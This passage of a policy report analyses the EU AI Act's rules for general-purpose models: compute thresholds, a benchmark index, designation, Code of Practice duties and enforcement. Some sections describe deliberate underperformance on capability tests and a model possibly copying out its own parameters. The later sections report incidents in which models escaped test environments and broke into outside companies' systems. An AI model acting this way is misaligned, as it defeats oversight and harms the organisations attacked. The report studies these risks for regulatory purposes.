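According to the study, the best point for notification is when the developer commits chips, because it is then reasonably certain but has not yet spent most of the compute. Elsewhere, the study puts this moment as early as three to four weeks before training. The exact timing will vary between companies, and the study's evidence is limited because developers disclose little about their planning.

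For the largest runs, a company can easily tell in advance that it will pass the threshold. A company that has reserved 16,384 H100 chips for three months would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Predicting this is harder for a company that updates a model continuously, since it may never make a single large commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company should notify when it adopts a training plan that it expects to take the model over the threshold within a set period.

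### Checking declared figures

The AI Office can demand records of training compute, training time and energy consumption, among other documents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026, The Next Web). But the provider supplies the documents, and it has an incentive to report a low compute figure if the true one is slightly above the threshold.

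The simplest check is to calculate the compute by both methods and compare the results. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator could make a third estimate by working out how many chip-hours the reported electricity consumption could have powered, but the quality of energy data is in question. In October 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives on such data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

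These comparisons can expose careless or crude under-reporting. They are much less useful near the threshold. A provider could declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.5 × 10^25, and the difference would be within the normal disagreement between methods. A provider could also invent a consistent set of figures.

Cloud companies' billing records could provide independent evidence of training compute. Thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks would point to a large training run, and the records would give an upper limit on its compute. However, a developer could split the work between several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres. Erben and colleagues note that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation or would have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest that model providers could voluntarily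 ask their cloud companies for records to support their declarations.

### Finding undeclared runs

If a provider doesn't declare a training run, the regulator must first discover it. Erben and colleagues discuss rules that would make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images.

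Such a register would need a fairly low limit. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster a tenth of that size, at 40 per cent utilisation, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Regulators could also check whether a model performs far better than its declared compute would suggest. The provider may have left some compute out of its declaration, or it may have trained the model efficiently, so a high score justifies further questions but proves little on its own.

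Whistleblowers could reveal what technical checks miss, because employees know which runs took place and what their company left out of its estimate. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues leave open whether AI companies' employees need further protection. A more ambitious proposal is to have chips log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology is not yet available and would need chipmakers and governments around the world to cooperate.

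The Commission's first formal requests to developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

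The EU could do part of this without new legislation, because the AI Office can already ask for chip-hours, utilisation, model size and token counts. Its staff could then run both calculations themselves.

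## Capability tests and user numbers as other routes into the EU's stricter tier

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still enter the EU's stricter tier in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a) of the Act, it qualifies if an evaluation shows it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model if it finds the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

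A model enters the stricter tier by the first route as soon as it meets the condition, while the second route requires a decision by the Commission. Under the first route, the provider has the same duty to notify and the same right to contest the classification as a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold.

### Turning benchmark scores into one number

The AI Act does not specify which tests show high-impact capabilities, or what score a model needs. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Without them, a developer whose 8 × 10^24 FLOP model performs about as well as the leading models has to judge for itself whether to notify the Commission.

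In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest settling such cases by running each model on six public benchmarks and combining the results into a single score. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
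|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, through questions with ten possible answers |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of mathematics questions |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Fixing faults in real software |
| MLE-bench Lite | Building machine-learning systems |

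The last two benchmarks test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. They are the most expensive to run, and the study's demonstration uses only the other four, with 33 models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardise the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average score of the 33 models and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. They then apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in science and programming too, so this sum mostly reflects what the benchmarks have in common, which the researchers interpret as general capability. The sum accounts for 69 per cent of the variation in the data, and each benchmark contributes between 23 and 26 per cent of the weight.

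Converted back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Index = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, M its score on MATH level 5, and H its score on HumanEval.

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it vary least, so standardising stretches them most.

The regulator sets the cut-off by choosing a reference model that it considers borderline. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an index of 0.99. The table below applies the formula and this cut-off to three invented models.

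| Invented model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Index | Reaches 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.18 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.87 | No |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.04 | Yes |

For model B, the calculation is 1.82 + 1.47 + 1.15 + 1.68 − 5.25 = 0.87. Model C differs from model B only by five percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about ten of the benchmark's 198 questions, which is enough to put it in the stricter tier.

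The study also offers a simpler version, in which the regulator can average the four scores. GPT-4o's average is 0.638 and model C's is 0.6375, so model C would miss the cut-off.

### Where the index and the FLOP count disagree

In the study, training compute and the capability index can classify the same model very differently. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the compute needed for the 10^25 presumption but has an index of 1.83, well above GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold compute but has an index of only 0.52. If the Commission adopted this index and cut-off, DeepSeek-V3 would enter the stricter tier because of its capabilities. Llama's provider would still have to notify the Commission because of the model's compute, but the index would give it some evidence for an exemption.

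These results depend heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, and they say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the cut-off were 2.79, the score of o1-preview (an early version of o1), only two of the 33 models would reach it, and DeepSeek-V3 would not. The statistical method ranks the models, but the regulator still has to decide how many count as the most advanced.

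Some of the data are also clearly wrong. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model has an index of −2.66, among the lowest in the study, because it kept reaching its length limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as scoring 73.3 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview's 73.0. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing scores and describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures.

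They tested the method's stability by removing benchmarks and models and by adding random errors to the scores. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Removing any one benchmark left a tau of at least 0.91, and removing any two left at least 0.80. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but it can still misclassify models near the cut-off. For example, Mistral Large has an index of 0.94, and a gain of 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have lifted it past GPT-4o.

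### Saturation, contamination and deliberate failure

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. In 2025 they thought HumanEval might already be saturated. In their data, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 per cent on HumanEval and 95 per cent on MATH level 5. The index cannot rise above 4.90 with these four benchmarks, however capable a model becomes.

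They therefore recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-off and test instructions every six months. This would be difficult through delegated acts, because the Parliament and Council have months to object to each one. The Commission could update guidelines faster, but these would not bind providers.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out. The proposal is vulnerable to this because it uses public benchmarks, which providers need to test their own models. A contaminated model looks more capable than it is and may be placed in the stricter tier by mistake. If the reference model is contaminated, the cut-off is too high and other models may be wrongly left out. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also keep some test questions hidden, which would reduce the problem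 but require the regulator to run some tests itself.

A provider trying to avoid the stricter tier would want low benchmark scores. It could train the model to fail particular tests, or run the tests in a way that brings out less of the model's ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and standardise how providers run the tests. They would also let the regulator's results prevail if these were substantially better than the provider's using the same method. They expect poor scores to put off customers too, but this deterrent is weak if the provider can advertise other results.

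To save money, the proposal would exempt models that score below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro from further tests, which would make cheating easier. Suppose the provider of hypothetical model A lowered the model's score from 80 to 64 per cent. The model's index would still be 1.77, far above the cut-off, but the provider would not have to calculate it.

The Commission now has better means of catching this. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it, when evaluating a model, to request access to the model's parameters and all the access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers are useful only if the Commission already has a reason to examine the model.

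Even an honest, up-to-date index would be a poor measure of particular dangers. It combines general abilities and discards much of what is unusual about a model, so a model that is exceptional at biology and average at everything else would get a middling score. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that coding benchmarks would be no use in assessing biological capabilities. A general index is a reasonable tool for the legal test in Article 51(1)(a), which compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models, but a score below the cut-off does not show that a model is safe.

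### Designation by the Commission

For the second route, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in *Annex XIII* to the Act:

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | The number of parameters |
| (b) | The quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens |
| (c) | Training compute, or the cost, time and energy of training as indications of it |
| (d) | The types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
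| (e) | Benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's adaptability, autonomy and access to tools |
| (f) | Whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market |
| (g) | The number of registered end-users |

The annex sets no weights for the criteria and no minimum number that a model must meet. Its only figure is in criterion (f), under which the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact through its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only that criterion. Unlike the 10^25 presumption, it does not put a model in the stricter tier unless the Commission designates the model.

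The Commission can start the process itself, including when it discovers a model that the provider should have reported to it. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's scientific panel has also been able to prompt the Commission with a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Hobbhahn is one of them.

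The panel can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter tier. The rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must either start using its powers, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model, or close the alert. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but the AI Office can refuse.

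Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A sharp fall in users might qualify, as might evidence that the leading models have moved far ahead. A provider that only thinks the original decision was wrong has no new reason and would have to challenge the decision in court. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

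The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list or any designation decision. Its web page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert, although the panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models. There is therefore no official confirmation that any model has entered the tier by either route. Providers may still have notified the Commission of high-impact capabilities, because it does not have to announce each notification.

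### Counting a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. Someone who reads an article written by AI doesn't count, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

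The study is mainly about bias. A chatbot that tends to argue for one side of a political question may shift each user's opinion only slightly, but the combined effect could be significant if millions of people use it. A popular model could also reinforce racial or gender stereotypes, spread one country's cultural norms or repeat false information about subjects such as climate change. A model can do any of this without being among the most capable. Röttger and colleagues consider these risks less severe than those of the most advanced models, since reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harm is almost certainly happening already.

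This comes closer than the compute threshold to the concern behind China's public-opinion trigger.

Under the proposal, every company that makes a model available to many people would report its number of EU users each month. A user would be someone who sends more than a minimum number of requests that month. Companies would count registered accounts, or internet addresses if users don't need an account. They would also count customers who connect the model to their own software.

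Suppose 3 million people use a model through its developer's chatbot and 500,000 use it through another company's app. The developer also has 2,000 business customers, including the app's owner, so the total would be 3,502,000. This would count the app's owner twice, once as a customer and again through its users, and would also count anyone who used both services twice. Röttger and colleagues expect such double counting to be negligible. Without separate figures from the app's owner, its 500,000 users would count as one customer.

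They expect that companies would have to report once they have thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They expect reach to matter for classification only when a model has millions of users. They reject public figures such as downloads and news coverage, which do not show how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, because people often don't know which model they are using.

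The proposal faces two legal problems: many of the companies that would have to report only host other developers' models, and the study does not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly figures from them.

The Act also leaves unclear whether reach alone is enough for designation. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. The provider of a popular model without such capabilities would therefore have a good argument against designation based only on user numbers. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as one factor among several, which is easier to defend.

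### Could the Commission designate a biology model?

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models developed by EvolutionaryScale. Users can enter part of a protein's amino acid chain, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model predicts the rest. It can help with vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should use Article 51(1)(b) to designate it, although its training compute of about 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold.

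Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The smallest version of ESM3 is free to download, so a user can run it without the safety filtering that EvolutionaryScale applies to the larger versions. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and the Act's preamble lists easier weapons development among the systemic risks. They conclude that the legislators had such dangers in mind.

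However, Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is one. Qureshi and colleagues concede that it does not seem to qualify under the Commission's guidelines, because it generates no human language and resembles the models of physical systems that the guidelines exclude. But they argue that the guidelines aren't binding, that ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology, and that even its smallest version exceeds the one billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98.

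This reading stretches the definition a long way. If many tasks within one science were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms could also be general-purpose. The reference to biological sequences could apply to a language model that also handles protein data, so it doesn't settle the question either. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, proposes testing generality across four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model that works only with proteins would probably do badly on this test.

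The compute figure creates a further difficulty. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and give the training data as 771 billion tokens. The standard formula gives a much lower result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

For the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure is almost certainly for that version. The free version, which is central to the argument about misuse, is probably well below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

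The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without running experiments. They acknowledge that getting materials and laboratory access is still a serious obstacle for an attacker. Designation could affect later releases, but it could not recall copies of the free version that people have already downloaded.

Qureshi and colleagues also suggest revising the guidelines, adding biological models to the EU's export controls, or amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longest but would be the soundest solution, because the Commission could then regulate a biology model for its risks without having to argue that it is general-purpose.

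## What the EU requires of models before and after release

Under the AI Act, providers can train a model without a licence and release it without official approval. They assess their own models and keep records, and those with systemic-risk models also report to the AI Office. The Commission can then question providers, test their models and, if necessary, order a model off the market. Article 53 sets duties for providers of all general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds more for those with systemic-risk models.

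### Duties for every general-purpose model

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, contains four main duties:

| What the provider must produce | Who sees it | Required for open-source models below the stricter tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | No |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that want to build on the model | No |
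| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | The Act does not require publication | Yes |
| A summary of the content used for training | The public | Yes |

Other companies need the information provided to them because they often have duties of their own. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, the Act's rules for AI systems may apply to the tool, and the company can't comply without knowing what the model does badly. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

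The copyright policy mainly concerns material on the web. EU law allows developers to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. Steptoe (2024), a law firm, notes that this duty applies to any model the provider places on the EU market, even if it was trained in a country with looser copyright rules.

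The public summary must follow a template from the AI Office and be "sufficiently detailed". By August 2026, a year after the duty began, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv.

### The open-source exemption

The provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. A model that is free to download but has a licence forbidding commercial use would not qualify.

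Providers of exempt open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These are arguably the duties that openness does least to replace, because anyone can test a downloaded model, but its parameters do not reveal which books or websites the developer copied.

Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. This limit makes sense, because a provider cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, and the model's estimated training compute is below the threshold for the stricter tier, so DeepSeek can probably use the exemption. It would lose the exemption if the Commission designated R1 a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities.

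### The stricter duties and the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

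The article does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days count as undue delay. Most of that detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments for systemic-risk models.

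The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

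A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has all the same legal duties, and has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything that applies to its models. The main benefit of signing is that a provider doesn't have to invent and defend its own method.

But signing does not create a presumption of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, could do that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

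### One model from notification to release

In the earlier example, a company estimates on 1 March that a training run will use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission on 15 March. Suppose it has signed the Code, finishes training in early July and wants to release the model on 1 September.

| Step | Deadline | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the company knows it will cross the threshold | 15 March |
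| Approve a safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 19 April |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | By 1 September |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | 1 September, or 22 September at the latest |
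| Update the report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 March |
| Review the framework | At least every 12 months after release | 1 September the following year |

The notification deadline comes from the Act and the others from the Code.

#### The safety framework

The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, so an established developer usually only has to update an existing one. It must include:

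- the points at which the company will run quick tests during development
- the level of risk it will accept
- the safeguards it will need as models become more capable
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

The framework also has to say who is responsible for what. A provider can meet this requirement by having a board committee oversee risk management and a senior executive monitor it. That executive must not also run research or product development, where the pressure to release is greatest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives providers a checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

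The central part of the framework is a set of risk tiers. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a company might use these three:

1. The model can find known faults in simple software.
2. In a test, it can break into an ordinary company's network without help.
3. It can do the same to a well-defended power grid operator.

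The company might decide to release a tier 2 model only with close monitoring, and not to release a tier 3 model at all.

The weakest point of this arrangement is that the company writes these tiers itself. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so two companies could accept different levels of risk and both claim to follow it. But they must justify their choices to the AI Office, and the Code requires the framework to be state-of-the-art, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. How much these requirements limit a lenient company depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak tiers.

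#### Assessment and decision

During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at the points it chose in its framework, for example each time the run has used another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Before release it must carry out a full assessment. Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
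- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.

For each risk, the company describes how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". The tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of questions would miss unexpected abilities.

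The company then compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's capabilities, users get around the safeguards, or the model improves after the assessment. If the model scores just below tier 3, for instance, the company may have to treat it as a tier 3 model.

If the company finds the risks acceptable, it can go ahead. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict access, then repeat the assessment. It might filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them or offer the model only to vetted users. The Code requires safeguards to suit how the company releases the model. Filters, for example, are a poor safeguard for a model with public parameters because users can remove them.

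The acceptance rule also covers developing and using the model. A signatory that finds the risks unacceptable during training is not supposed to continue until it has dealt with them. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a condition for training, but the company decides whether it has met that condition.

#### The model report

By the day of release, the company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. It also includes:

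- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

Smaller companies can give less detail.

The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim version with its main justification. In the example, the AI Office might not receive the full test results until three weeks after the public started using the model. The AI Office will already have the framework and can ask questions earlier, but the Code sets no fixed period for it to study a finished model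 before release.

### Duties after release

The company has to keep monitoring what the model can do and how people use it. The Code requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Giving outsiders access is one of the Code's most useful provisions, because they can check claims that the AI Office may not have time to test.

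The company must update its report if something undermines the reasons for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also complete a new assessment before releasing a significant change to the model.

Security duties continue until the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them. At a minimum, the company must defend against insiders and against criminal groups as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The model counts as a possible insider, since it might copy its own parameters out of the company. The company must plan for attacks by a foreign state only if it expects them, as developers of the most advanced models presumably should.

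The Code also replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| What the model directly or indirectly caused | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

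The time to report starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A company can skip the six-monthly updates and the free access for evaluators if its new model scores no better on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and the company has no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. This avoids pointless work on minor releases. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

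### Models used only inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the attack, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Whether the AI Act applies to a model used only internally is disputed.

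The duties generally start when the provider places the model on the market, which means first supplying it, paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. Offering a download, a chatbot or an API clearly counts. A company that only uses a model itself may not be supplying it to anyone.

The argument that the Act covers internal use starts from Recital 97 of its preamble. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU.

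The same recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies some internal use is covered, and the Commission adopts that reading in its guidelines. For example, a company that relies on an unreleased model to run its customer service would probably have placed that model on the market.

A rule that applied only on release would also miss accidents that happen while a company is using a model internally. Andrš points out that AI companies increasingly use models to help develop new ones, often entirely inside the company. Safety testing at release could come too late if the model had already escaped or helped to build its successor.

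The opposing argument relies on the articles of the Act, which carry more legal weight than the preamble. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion. A company that uses an unreleased model only at its American offices can also argue that it has supplied nothing on the EU market.

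The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that breaks out of a simulated environment has reached the real world, but the company did not plan a real-world test.

The case for coverage is therefore strong when a company regularly uses a model to provide its products, especially in the EU, but weak for an experimental model that has left an American laboratory only by accident, if at all. Companies that have signed the Code have made a broader commitment, since their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using. But the chapter defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so an experimental model might still fall outside it.

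The Commission may be able to act on the Hugging Face incident without settling the question. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part in the attack. If Sol was on the EU market, the Commission could examine whether OpenAI had properly assessed and reduced its risks. It could do the same for an experimental model that OpenAI later released, because the Commission counts development as part of a model's lifecycle.

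Incident reporting raises a similar problem. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was legally reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. Unlike the Code, it does not list cyberattacks separately. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it does not have to report a break-in that caused no serious damage.

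### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's availability, and have the provider withdraw or recall it. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Fines are capped at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Stan notes that a company can also be fined for refusing to provide information, although Euractiv reports that the Commission first has to repeat its request.

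The Commission unit responsible for this work had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. They need technical knowledge comparable to that of the companies they supervise, and developers can release new models faster than a small team can examine them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, Mätzler reports. These channels could help it decide which models to examine first.

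In its first formal requests, on 24 August 2026, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models three main things, according to Euractiv:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety advice
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some.

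By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their models, the German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that a model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

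Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Google disclosed a similar case in September. During a cybersecurity test, one of its Gemini models guessed credentials and got into the systems of three companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Reports of the October questions mention only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission does not have to publish its requests, so it may have questioned Google too.

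*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If either company challenges the outcome of an investigation in court, the judges may have to decide how far the Act applies to internal testing.

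Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension still covers some large models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

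## Whether 10^25 FLOP still picks out the right models

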